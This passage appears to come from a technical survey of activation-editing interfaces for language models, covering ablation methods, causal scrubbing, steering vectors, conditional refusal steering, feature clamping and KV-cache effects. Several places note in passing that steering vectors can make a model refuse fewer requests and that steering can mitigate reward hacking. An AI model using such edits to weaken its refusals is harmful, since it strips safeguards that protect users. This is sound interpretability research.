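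Resample ablation writes a different value into each prompt of a batch, and so does mean ablation with one average per template. An interface that accepts only one vector for the entire batch supports neither. To support both, an interface could accept a payload with a separate entry for each row, or a list of source rows. With the list [3, 1, 4, 2], the server would give row 1 the activation from row 3, row 2 the activation from row 1, and so on. The interface also needs a rule for rows of different lengths. Li and Janson cut off the end of sources that were too long and padded those that were too short on the left.

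The draws have to be repeatable. A random seed is compact, but it reproduces the same draws only if the software generates random numbers in the same order, and a change in batch size can alter that order. A list of sources avoids this problem. It also shows when a prompt has received its own activation, which happens in a quarter of the draws in the worked example and has no effect. Seeds can be enough when everything else is fixed. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, saved the software versions and the seeds for the test prompts and control samples, and reruns of three experiments reproduced every result file exactly, apart from the timestamp.

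### Causal scrubbing

Resampling one component tests whether that component matters. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a whole computation by resampling every activation that, according to the explanation, could change without affecting the result.

The example in Redwood Research's post is a model that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D checks whether at least one of them passed. Under this hypothesis, the third number and component C don't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can take A's output from the run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. B's output can't come from that run, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't. C's output can come from any run. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well after the swaps as before.

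The full algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each component that the hypothesis calls important, it draws a new input that agrees with the original on the relevant feature, then does the same for that component's own inputs. A might compute its check from the first number of one input and the second and third numbers of another, giving a value that no single prompt produced. The interface must therefore let users copy activations out of edited runs as well as ordinary ones.

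The interface must also accept a separate source for each edit. Redwood Research's algorithm uses one random input for all the unimportant activations that feed the same component. The appendix explains that drawing a separate input for each tests a stricter hypothesis, since it also breaks any correlation between them. The user can make all these draws without the server's help, because the rule (is the first number above 3?) applies to the prompts themselves. The server needs only a list of sources, not the hypothesis. A seed would work only if the server also had the rule.

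Each route from input to output can need its own source. Miller and colleagues note that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full procedure impractical.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish the harm done by deleting useful information from the harm done by misleading values, which they call "spoofing". In their example, a model must tell two inputs apart and can do so only through one component. If the component's information were simply deleted, the model should give each answer a probability of one half. If the researcher instead writes in the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer with complete confidence.

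To reduce spoofing they look for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(output with a written in, unedited output)

In the worked example, with squared difference as the loss, a* is 3.375, because 3.375 − 2.5 = 0.875, the average of the unedited outputs. The average squared difference from the unedited output is 2.30 for a*, 2.44 for mean ablation, 3.06 for zero ablation and 4.59 for resample ablation, although resample ablation did best when only the averages were compared. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do better than a*. They also show that if the rest of the model is linear and the loss is a squared difference, a* is the mean.

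Because real models are nonlinear, Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Each step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the value written, so write access alone isn't enough. The developer could offer the gradient at that site or run the search on the server. Once the constant is known, applying it is an ordinary replacement. In one version, Li and Janson used the same constant at every position after the first, so it fits a prompt of any length. They acknowledge that the search may find a value that activates a mechanism the model didn't previously use for the task.

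### Ablating a single attention head

An attention module joins its heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes them before they reach the residual stream. Suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the projection turns these into their sum and their difference, (4, 2). Setting the 3 to zero before the projection removes the first head and gives (1, −1). Setting the first number to zero after the projection gives (0, 2), which is not the result of removing either head.

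Huang found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small, on a task that involved copying a repeated sequence of words. Across the 144 heads, the effects of zeroing a head-sized slice after the projection had a correlation of only 0.057 with the effects of the correct edit. None of the five heads that looked most important under one method were among the top five under the other.

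An interface for head ablation needs a site between the heads and the output projection, addressed by layer and head number. Zero, mean and resample ablation give the same result there as on the head's projected contribution, because the projection is linear. The vectors at this site also have fewer dimensions, a twelfth as many in GPT-2 small. Huang's code includes tests that a service could adopt, which check that the edit changes the requested head's slice and no other, and that removing the edit restores the original output exactly.

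### Directional ablation

A researcher may want to remove one property, such as sentiment, from the residual stream and leave everything else there. This is possible if the property corresponds to a direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that several ways of fitting a sentiment direction to film reviews arrived at nearly the same one. With v as that direction, scaled to length one, directional ablation is

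h becomes h − (h·v) v

The dot product h·v is the p in the formula for the cap. If h is (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), p is 2.6 and directional ablation gives (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v. Replacing v with −v gives the same result, because the two minus signs cancel.

Directional ablation, like the cap, is a read-modify-write edit. The new value depends on the one already at the site, so adding a fixed vector can't reproduce it. A user with read access can do the edit slowly, by reading p in one run and sending −pv for each token in the next. But if the edit applies at every layer, removing the component at layer 1 changes p at layer 2, so an 80-layer model needs 80 reading runs. During generation, these runs must be repeated for each new token, which makes 24,000 exchanges for a 300-token reply. A server that computes p itself needs only one pass over each token and one 16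 KB vector from the user.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* projects the same direction out at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could otherwise write it back. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) edits the residual stream at two points per layer and at every token. At that rate, an 80-layer model needs about 64,000 small edits for a 100-token prompt and a 300-token reply.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) used this procedure to remove a sentiment axis from three language models. This made the models less accurate at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, while removing random directions of the same length did not. Some of that difference could come from the size of the edit. In a stream 8,192 numbers wide, an activation's component along a uniformly random direction is typically about 1/90 of the activation's length, so removing it changes very little. *Do Language Models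 Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) controls for size by matching the energy of the changes. One way to do this is h − (h·v) r, which measures along v but subtracts along a random direction r. To support this, an interface has to accept two directions in one edit.

The same work removes several emotion directions together. The server can subtract them one after another if they are perpendicular. Otherwise, removing the second puts back some of the first, so the user has to convert them to a perpendicular set beforehand.

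Directional ablation also inherits the weakness of zero ablation. Suppose p is 6 on positive reviews, 4 on neutral text and 2 on negative reviews. Setting p to 0 makes every text look more negative than any real review. The remedy is to choose the amount t that should remain:

h becomes h + (t − p) v

With t = 0 this is directional ablation, and with t = 4 it is mean ablation along v. Taking t from another prompt gives the one-dimensional patch in the pronoun experiment by Wu and colleagues, and t = min(p, τ) gives the cap described earlier. A server that can compute p at the site can support all of these given only a direction, a number for each row and, for the cap, a threshold.

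## Steering vectors during text generation: keeping an edit in force from token to token

The sign of a steering vector v matters, whereas directional ablation has the same effect with v as with −v. Adding v to a model's activations might make it refuse more requests, and adding −v might make it refuse fewer. The vector's length sets how far the activations move. Patching and ablation experiments often score only the token that follows a prompt, but researchers mostly steer to change a whole reply, so the edit has to act across many forward passes.

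### Making and adding the vector

Researchers usually make a steering vector by running the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one behaviour and averaging the difference between the activations. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which showed a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They made two copies of each question, each ending in the letter of a different answer, and read the residual stream at that letter. For N questions, the vector is

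v = (1/N) × sum over questions of [h(behaviour's letter) − h(other letter)]

Suppose activations are only two numbers long. A question about politics gives (5, 10) with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and (2, 9) with the other letter. A question about poetry gives (6, −3) and (3, −2). The differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their average, v, is (3, 0). The second number mostly depends on the question's topic, and its differences cancel in the average. The difference between the letters "A" and "B" cancels in the same way, but only if the matching answer is sometimes A and sometimes B.

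The two prompts in a pair should differ only in the behaviour. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a method for steering a model from one word to another, contrasts "treasury" with "bank" using two guessing tasks. Both tasks give the clues money and finance. The task for "bank" adds teller and account, and the one for "treasury" adds bonds and reserve. Subtracting one task's activations from the other's should remove what the shared clues contribute.

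How well a vector works also depends on where the researcher reads the activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, made vectors from several kinds of source text and applied them in the same way to three open models. Vectors read from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour had an average success rate of 0.476, compared with 0.198 for vectors averaged over the tokens of an answer that already showed the behaviour. Both rates come from the best layer and strength found in a search, so a first attempt would probably do worse.

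The user can make a vector this way without seeing any activations. For paired prompts, the mean of the differences equals the difference between the two means, as Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) note in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. A server that stores means for mean ablation can therefore subtract one mean from the other and store the result under a handle.

To steer, the user picks a strength a, and the server changes the residual stream at the chosen site:

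h becomes h + a v

Panickssery and colleagues added steering vectors, scaled by a multiplier a, after layer 13 of Llama 2 13B Chat at every position after the user's instruction. As a went from −1 to 0 to +1, the average probability of the answer that showed hallucination rose from 0.42 to 0.54 to 0.78. For sycophancy the figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding that vector didn't make the sycophantic answer more likely. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form text worse.

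The size of the edit depends on both the strength and the length of v. Panickssery and colleagues kept the length of the mean difference, whereas *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) scaled its vectors to length one. An interface that rescales vectors without the user's knowledge would therefore change the size of the edit.

Choi and Weber took their directions from classifiers trained to tell emotions apart, and steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct towards joy or anger with a strength of 1 at three layers. Human raters gave the joyful sentences 8.68 out of 10 for coherence and the angry ones 2.47. About 40 percent of the recognisable words in the angry sentences were swear words. The experiment had only 20 sentences per condition and no unsteered sentences for comparison, but it suggests that a strength suited to one direction can be far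 too high for another.

Some methods add several vectors at once. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that computes them from only one pair of prompts. IBM's notebook *Activation Addition (ActAdd)* demonstrates the method on GPT-2 XL. It subtracts the layer 6 activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplies the difference by 5 and adds it to the user's prompt from a chosen position onwards. The difference contains one vector per token of the pair's prompts, so the interface has to accept a sequence of vectors and a starting position. With a vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation, two of the notebook's four test prompts led to text about weddings.

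### Edits that a fixed addition can't express

Adding a v moves every activation by the same amount, however long or short the activation is. Norm-preserving steering scales the sum back to the original length:

h becomes (h + a v) × |h| / |h + a v|

where |h| is the length of h. Take h = (5, 12), which has length 13, with v = (1, 0) and a = 4. The sum is (9, 12), which has length 15, and multiplying by 13/15 gives (7.8, 10.4). The activation has moved by 2.8 along v instead of 4. Its second number has fallen from 12 to 10.4, although v has no component there, so the rescaling also weakens whatever else the activation represents. IBM's toolkit offers this as an option, intended to keep activations within the range that later layers normally receive.

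Rotation also preserves length. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a method called Angular Steering, which rotates the activation within a plane. If p and q are the amounts of the activation along two perpendicular directions in that plane, rotating by an angle θ gives

p becomes p cos θ − q sin θ, and q becomes p sin θ + q cos θ

and leaves everything outside the plane alone. A variant rotates only activations that already point partly towards the target direction. To support rotation, an interface must accept two directions and an angle, and the server has to measure p and q at the site.

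Other methods choose the strength at each token so that every steered activation has the same component along v. This is the edit h + (t − p) v from the discussion of directional ablation, with a fixed t. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that this edit doesn't imitate the effect of an instruction in the prompt, which changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Its method therefore uses different strengths at different tokens.

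#### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones if the server adds it to every prompt. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST that adds the vector only if the prompt's activations pass a test. The test uses a second vector c, the condition vector, which they make from contrasting prompts such as harmful and harmless requests:

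h becomes h + f(s) a v, with f(s) = 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise

Here s is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c. If c has length one, s is |h·c| / |h|, the length of the projection divided by the length of the activation. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), s is 0.6. In practice, the method also applies a nonlinear function to the projection. At some layers it steers when s is below the threshold instead, so the user must also be able to choose the direction of the comparison.

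The test and the edit can use different layers. When *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared CAST with another method on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the test used layer 3 and the edit changed layers 15 to 23, so the server could decide and steer in the same pass. If the test used a later layer than the edit, the server would have to wait for the next pass or run the prompt again. The threshold was 0.006, which leaves little room for rounding error.

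Lee and colleagues test the condition once, during prefill, and add the vector in every later pass if the prompt met it. The server has to store the result for each prompt in a batch until that prompt's reply ends. IBM's implementation lets users choose whether to steer the prefill pass too, and whether the test uses the last token's activations or the average over tokens. If the server reuses a cached part of the prompt, it doesn't have the activations needed to average over the whole prompt.

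The test can also trigger the edit on the wrong prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that CAST reduced accuracy on two sets of maths problems to 0 percent in every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the condition values of most maths problems fell in the range that triggers refusal. An interface should therefore return the condition value s and report whether the edit ran. Otherwise, the user can't tell a badly chosen condition from a badly chosen steering vector.

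#### Clamping a feature

Clamping sets one feature of a sparse autoencoder to a chosen value. For each feature, the autoencoder has a vector w and an offset b, which measure how strongly the feature is present, and a direction d, which writes it back into the activation. In the simplest design the feature's strength is g = max(0, w·h + b). To clamp it to a value m,

h becomes h + (m − g) d

If m is 5, this adds 5d at a token where the feature is absent and subtracts 3d at a token where its strength is 8. A fixed addition would apply the same change at both tokens.

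After clamping, the feature's measured value may differ from m, because the server measures with w and writes with d. For example, if m is 5 and w·h + b is −1, then g is 0 and the server adds 5d. If w·d is 0.8, this raises the measurement to −1 + 4 = 3. To find out how strongly the later layers receive the feature, a user has to read the site again after the edit.

For this simple design, the payload is two vectors and two numbers. Other autoencoders count a feature only if it is among the k strongest, so the server has to compute every feature. With 65,536 features and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, the vectors that measure them take about 1 GB at 2 bytes per number. Ye and colleagues also steered with autoencoder features, but they added them like ordinary steering vectors, so they didn't have to measure them.

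### A 12-token prompt and three new tokens

The next table follows a model as it processes a prompt of 12 tokens and generates three more, with positions numbered from 1.

| Pass | Positions processed | Token produced | Positions in the cache afterwards | "Position 5" | "Last position" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prefill) | 1–12 | 13 | 1–12 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 (decode) | 13 | 14 | 1–13 | nothing | 13 |
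| 3 (decode) | 14 | 15 | 1–14 | nothing | 14 |

The model doesn't process token 15 unless the reply continues, and until then that token has no activations to edit.

The activations at a site are stored in an array with one row per position in the current pass. In pass 2 the array has a single row, so a hook that indexes the fifth row will fail or do nothing, and a hook that indexes the first row will edit position 13 instead of position 1.

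An interface should therefore accept absolute positions, counted from the start of the text. The server can compute a row's absolute position by adding the number of tokens already in the cache to the row number. In pass 2 this gives 12 + 1 = 13, so the pass doesn't contain position 5.

Some hooks guess the phase from the number of rows instead. A request for help on Hugging Face's forum, *Dual-Phase Softmax Steering on Llama-2 Residual Stream Yields Identical POPE Results*, describes code that treats more than one row as prefill and one row as decoding. This works for the trace above but fails for a one-token prompt, and for a longer prompt if the server has cached all but the last token. If the server splits prefill into several passes, a hook meant to edit only the prompt's last token edits the last token of each piece.

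The same forum post explains why the phase matters for yes-or-no questions. The model produces "yes" or "no" at the end of prefill, so steering that starts with the first decode step comes too late.

### What stays in the KV cache

Suppose the model has 80 layers, and a user adds a vector to the residual stream at position 5, after layer 20, during prefill. Each layer computes its keys and values from the stream that reaches it, so the change spreads as follows:

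1. Layers 1 to 20 have already computed their keys and values, which stay as they were.
2. Layer 21 reads the changed stream at position 5 and computes a different key and value there. At positions 6 to 12, its keys and values are still the same.
3. Attention in layer 21 carries the change from position 5 to later positions. From layer 22 onwards, the keys and values at positions 5 to 12 can all differ.
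4. Positions 1 to 4 can't attend to position 5, so their keys and values stay the same in every layer.

With one cache entry per layer and position, the prompt has 80 × 12 = 960 entries. The edit can change one entry in layer 21 and 59 × 8 = 472 in layers 22 to 80, or 473 in total. The server keeps the changed entries, so later tokens attend to them in passes 2 and 3 even though no edit runs in those passes. An edit after layer 80 would leave the cache unchanged, because no later layer would read the edited activation. At position 5 it would have no effect on the generated text, and at position 12 it would change only the scores for token 13.

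An edit that starts in pass 2 leaves all 960 entries as they were, because no later pass computes positions 1 to 12 again. It also can't affect the choice of token 13. If it acts after layer 20, it changes the entries for position 13 in layers 21 to 80, and pass 3 reads those entries even if the edit has stopped by then. To remove the edit from the cache, the server would have to recompute every position from 13 onwards without it, and the tokens chosen under steering would still be in the text.

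Steering at every pass therefore affects the model both directly and through the cache. At position 14, the server adds the vector, and the model also attends to cache entries that earlier additions changed. Belitsky and colleagues argue that this build-up makes ordinary steering unstable, and they instead edit the cache once, after prefill.

Caching can also change what an instruction does. Suppose the user asks for a vector to be added at the last position in every pass. With a cache, the edits made at positions 12 and 13 in passes 1 and 2 still affect pass 3. Without a cache, pass 3 recomputes positions 1 to 14 and edits only position 14, so positions 12 and 13 return to their unedited values. An instruction to steer every position from 12 onwards gives the same result with or without a cache, apart from rounding.

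In a conversation, the steered reply becomes part of the next prompt. If the server keeps the cache, the model continues to read the steered entries. If the server rebuilds the cache from the text, steering that applies only to newly generated tokens will skip the old reply, and the model will read unsteered entries. The same conversation can then continue differently depending on how long the server kept the cache. The project page *Improving Activation Steering* calls the build-up of steered entries "KV-cache contamination". It reports that the text became less coherent from turn to turn even when single replies looked good, while control through the prompt alone stayed stable.

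A server should record which edits produced each cache entry, in particular to avoid reusing steered entries for another user's unsteered request.

### Choosing when the edit applies

The table compares five schedules on the same 12-token prompt, for an edit after layer 20 of the 80-layer model.

| Schedule | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Prompt entries it can change (of 960) | Can it change token 13? |
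|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 1–12 | – | – | 720 | yes |
| Generated-only | – | 13 | 14 | 0 | no |
| Prediction positions | 12 | 13 | 14 | 60 | yes |
| Every-token | 1–12 | 13 | 14 | 720 | yes |
| Time window covering only position 13 | – | 13 | – | 0 | no |

Turner and colleagues' method edits activations only at prompt positions, and usually at just some of them. ReFT, which learns its edit, also changes activations only at prompt tokens. Zhengxuan Wu (2025) points out in *On representation steering* that such an edit adds essentially no arithmetic for each new token, because it is finished before decoding starts.

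Ye and colleagues added their vectors only during generation, while Choi and Weber's hooks added theirs at every position in every pass, including the prompt. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines steering on the activation from which the model predicts each token of the response, which gives the schedule in the third row. This schedule differs from generated-only steering by one position, the one that predicts the first token of the reply, so generated-only steering has no effect on a one-token reply.

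"After the prompt" can mean after the user's instruction or after prefill. Panickssery and colleagues describe adding their vector at all positions after the user's instruction. Suppose a researcher asks a multiple-choice question and supplies the opening bracket of the answer, so that the model only has to produce "A" or "B". The bracket comes after the instruction, but the model processes it during prefill. An edit that begins with the first decode step would miss the bracket and leave the answer unchanged. The interface should let the user give the start as an absolute position, whether it falls in prefill or decoding.

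The user also needs to set where steering stops. For a fixed window, this can be another absolute position, such as 40. But the length of a reply, or of the model's reasoning before it, isn't known in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, discussed earlier, steers only the reasoning tokens, so the server has to stop steering when the model produces the marker that ends the reasoning.

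The server has to reapply the edit in every pass between the start and the stop. Wu calculates that adding one vector at one layer of a typical model with 7 billion parameters increases the arithmetic by only about 0.0002 percent. But the server must keep the vector and its schedule attached to the request until the reply ends. Otherwise the user would have to resend the edit for each pass, and a 300-token reply would take 300 exchanges.

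### Varying the strength and reacting to the text

If the user knows in advance how the strength should change, the interface can accept a list with one value per generated token, such as 8 for the first ten tokens and 4 after that. The interface also needs a rule for replies longer than the list. The values can all scale the same steering vector, so sending the list takes far less data than sending a new vector for each pass.

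Strengths that depend on what the model is doing have to come from the server. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, adjust the strength at each step according to the model's predictions. Their method scales up the cached keys of the tokens that contain the user's instruction, so that later tokens attend to them more. For each new token it works like this:

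1. Run an ordinary pass and record the probability of each possible next token.
2. Run the pass again with the scaled keys in all layers, and see which token now comes first.
3. Accept that token if its probability in the ordinary pass was at least β times that of the ordinary pass's favourite.
4. Otherwise, halve the number of steered layers, keeping those with the most influence, and try again. If no layers remain, use the ordinary prediction.

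If β is 0.5 and the ordinary pass gives its most likely token a probability of 60 percent, a steered token is accepted if the ordinary pass gave it at least 30 percent. In a 32-layer model, one token could take an ordinary pass and six steered passes, steering 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1 layers. The method skips steering when the ordinary pass's second most likely token is too unlikely to be accepted, and Kang and Kim report an average slowdown of about 16 percent. Average accuracy on three instruction-following benchmarks, one of which they designed, rose from 70.0 to 76.5 percent.

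An interface that supports retrying a generation step has to let the server run the step several times from the same cache and discard the keys and values of rejected attempts. The server also has to scale the original keys each time, because scaling keys that were already scaled would increase the strength with every attempt.

Triggers start or stop an edit in response to the text. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a system for steering models, lets users tie an edit to particular tokens, to positions, or to the prefill or decode phase. It treats steering as a function that runs when a condition holds, and the condition can also depend on the model's activations.

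A trigger on a generated token can't affect the pass that chooses that token. If the user wants to steer whenever the word "however" appears, and the model generates it as token 14 in the trace above, the server can detect it only at the end of pass 2. It can then edit the word's own activations in pass 3, which changes token 15 at the earliest. If the word is in the prompt, the server can find it before prefill begins and edit that position in pass 1. Triggers should match token ids rather than spelling, because a word can split into several tokens. In that case the server has to wait for the last token before it can match the word.

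A trigger on activations can act sooner. If the server checks a condition after layer 10, it can steer from layer 11 onwards in the same pass and so influence the token that pass produces. The user has to specify whether the edit applies only to that pass or continues. In CAST, once the prompt has met the condition, steering stays on for the whole reply. If the server checked the trigger at every pass, steering could switch off again, but the cache entries it had already changed would stay changed.

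## Experiments on whether the replacement value and position change the result

Several researchers have tested the same question on the same model with different edits and got different answers. Most of these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-2, released in 2019. Papers from 2025 and 2026 have repeated some of them on newer models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Corrupting a prompt with noise or with another name

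In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" for GPT-2 XL. One replaced the landmark with another, such as the Colosseum. The other added random noise to the vectors of the landmark's tokens, as in causal tracing. On 145 pairs of prompts, they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the landmark's last token, and moved this window through the model. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost vanished with the swapped landmark, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

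So a researcher who used noise would have concluded that the middle layers recall the fact, while one who swapped the landmark would have had much weaker evidence for that. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapping gave a clearer result than noise.

Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in GPT-2 small, using 500 of the sentences about Mary and John. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. After the names were swapped, these heads attended to the other name in the same way. With noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), so the noise disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing the information it needed. Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention brought back the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but about half of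 it after noise (0.49).

In 2024, Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's token vectors with a constant instead of corrupting them with noise. They used gradient descent to tune the constant so that the restored run matched the clean one as closely as possible. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, whereas the best window under noise recovered 20.2 percent. The tuning favours large effects, which could explain the higher peak. It cannot explain why the average effect around layers 15 to 23 was smaller with the tuned constant (1.7 percent) than with noise (7.0 percent).

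Noise requires an edit at the input, while a swap only requires the user to send another prompt. The server has to reuse the same random draw of noise in the corrupted run and the restored runs. Otherwise, part of the measured effect would come from the difference between draws.

### Restoring one layer or several

The window of five layers also affects the result. In the same 2023 study, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with noise, restored MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, and measured the probability of the right answer. They compared the effect of restoring neighbouring layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. The peak for joint restoration was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

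Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. Restoring several layers at once keeps corrupted information from passing between them, and the layers may together carry out a computation that none completes alone. A peak therefore belongs to the whole window, not to the layer at its centre. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

An interface that accepts only one edit per pass can't reproduce the effect of making several edits together, and adding up their separate effects would usually underestimate it by a sixth or more.

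### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024) also make the most direct comparison of ablation values. They ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the Mary-and-John sentences and measured how much the output differed from the unedited model's. They compared the results with those for a matched prompt, a copy of the sentence with other names chosen at random.

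| Value written | Damage at the median component, relative to optimal ablation | Rank correlation with the matched-prompt results |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| value from a random prompt (resample) | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| mean | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| value from the matched prompt | 1.1 times | 1 |
| optimal constant | 1 | 0.907 |

No method that ignores the prompt can do less damage than optimal ablation, so the first column shows only how much more damage the other methods do. The second column is more useful for finding which components the model relies on. Zero ablation ranked the components in a noticeably different order.

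The replacement value often matters less in newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, after ablating the 1 percent of units most involved in the task. The edit replaced each unit's activation with either zero or its average on grammatical sentences. Across grammatical phenomena, the performance drops from the two edits correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The average activations in the first five are within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so the two edits wrote almost the same number. GPT-2's averages often differ clearly from zero. The agreement between the edits doesn't show that the chosen units were especially important, since mean ablation of those units lowered performance by 7.88 percent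 on average, not far above the 5.82 percent for random units.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, knocking out the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reduced performance by 40.6 percent with zeros and 36.3 percent with means. The standard deviations were 6.8 and 5.9, so the gap is within the variation between samples.

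But the similarity between zero and mean ablation doesn't extend to values from a matched prompt. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1 percent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contributed most to language tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 points when each neuron's value was replaced with its value on an alternative input, and by 6.2 points when it was replaced with the neuron's average over a corpus. Accuracy on other tasks changed by only 0.4 and 0.6 points, respectively. Both methods support the conclusion that these neurons specialise in language, but the effect was about three times as large with the alternative input, probably because of spoofing, in which a value from another input misleads the model.

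An interface that offered only zero ablation would therefore work well for some models and give misleading results for others. If the server lets users read a component's average activation, they can use it to check which case applies. Otherwise, they can run both zero and mean ablation and compare the results.

### How the score of a circuit depends on the test

When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit for the Mary-and-John task, 87 percent of the logit difference survived. This share is the circuit's score. In 2024, Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in GPT-2 small again and changed one detail at a time:

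- Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score.
- Ablating the other components at every token position, instead of leaving the circuit's own positions alone, lowered it too.
- Ablating connections between components raised it. Combined with named positions, this version matches the original hypothesis best, yet its median score was well over 100 percent.
- Averaging over a larger reference set raised it.

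The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit alone has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 100 percent. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 percent. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave a substantially higher score on the real circuit, where a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. This is another reason for an interface to return results for each prompt.

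The test also determines which circuits an automatic search finds. Miller and colleagues ran three search algorithms on two compiled models, including the one that reports the share of x's. The algorithms appeared to fail when the researchers judged them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, but all three were perfect against the circuit for resample ablation, which they used or approximated.

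Li and Janson's results give a reason to distrust a circuit's low score under ablation. Under other ablations, an automatic search found circuits that were smaller than the hand-made one and did 84 to 85 percent less damage on the Mary-and-John task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one did only 29 percent less damage. By that test, the hand-made circuit was already close to the best available, and much of its apparent weakness came from misleading values in the ablated parts.

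The server can ablate only the connection from head A to head B by subtracting A's output from B's input and adding the replacement value. This takes a separate edit for each pair of components.

### All positions or named positions

Patching every position sounds like the safer choice, since it can't miss the right one. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) shows what can go wrong. It studied models that take speech as input, on tasks such as telling a question from a statement by its intonation, and patched hidden states between runs:

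| Layer | Positions patched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer position | almost no effect |
| 26 in the Qwen model, 25 in Phi-4 | answer position | shifts the output as expected, in opposite directions for the two patches |
| same | all positions | can shift the output, but inconsistently and sometimes the opposite way |

The experiment in the last row replaced many token states at once, so the output combined the effect of the state that mattered with the effects of all the others. The inconsistent results show that the effect comes from the answer position. A user whose interface always edits the whole sequence would have seen only the result in the last row.

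The best position also depends on the layer. Besides negated statements, Laubrock examined judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. From the middle layers onwards, copying the states at the positions after the text transferred the effect of fine-tuning from one checkpoint to another, but copying the states of the text itself did not. In earlier layers, the text's states contributed in one of the two models he traced.

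Researchers also choose which positions in the prompt to corrupt, and this choice can change the result. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name, they found at most one of the three name-copying heads with most measures. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost all measures. The output measure can also change the relative size of effects at different positions. In GPT-2 XL with swapped landmarks, the MLP effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, and 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

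### Activations the model never produces

Noise and zeros are artificial, but values from real runs can also produce unnatural activations when an edit replaces only part of a vector. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose natural activations are pairs of numbers no more than 1 from the origin, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore unnatural.

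They also measured the problem for three methods: adding the difference between two average activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching along a direction found by an optimiser. All three moved the activations further from the natural distribution than two natural samples are from each other.

Whether an unnatural replacement value does harm depends on how later layers use it. If they don't use the direction in which the activation has moved, the deviation doesn't change their output. If the value activates a mechanism that is inactive on real text, the model may give the expected answer through a computation unrelated to its usual one. Grant and colleagues add that the same deviation can be harmless for one claim and harmful for another. For example, an edit might leave the final answer intact but change an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim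 about that layer.

### Backup components

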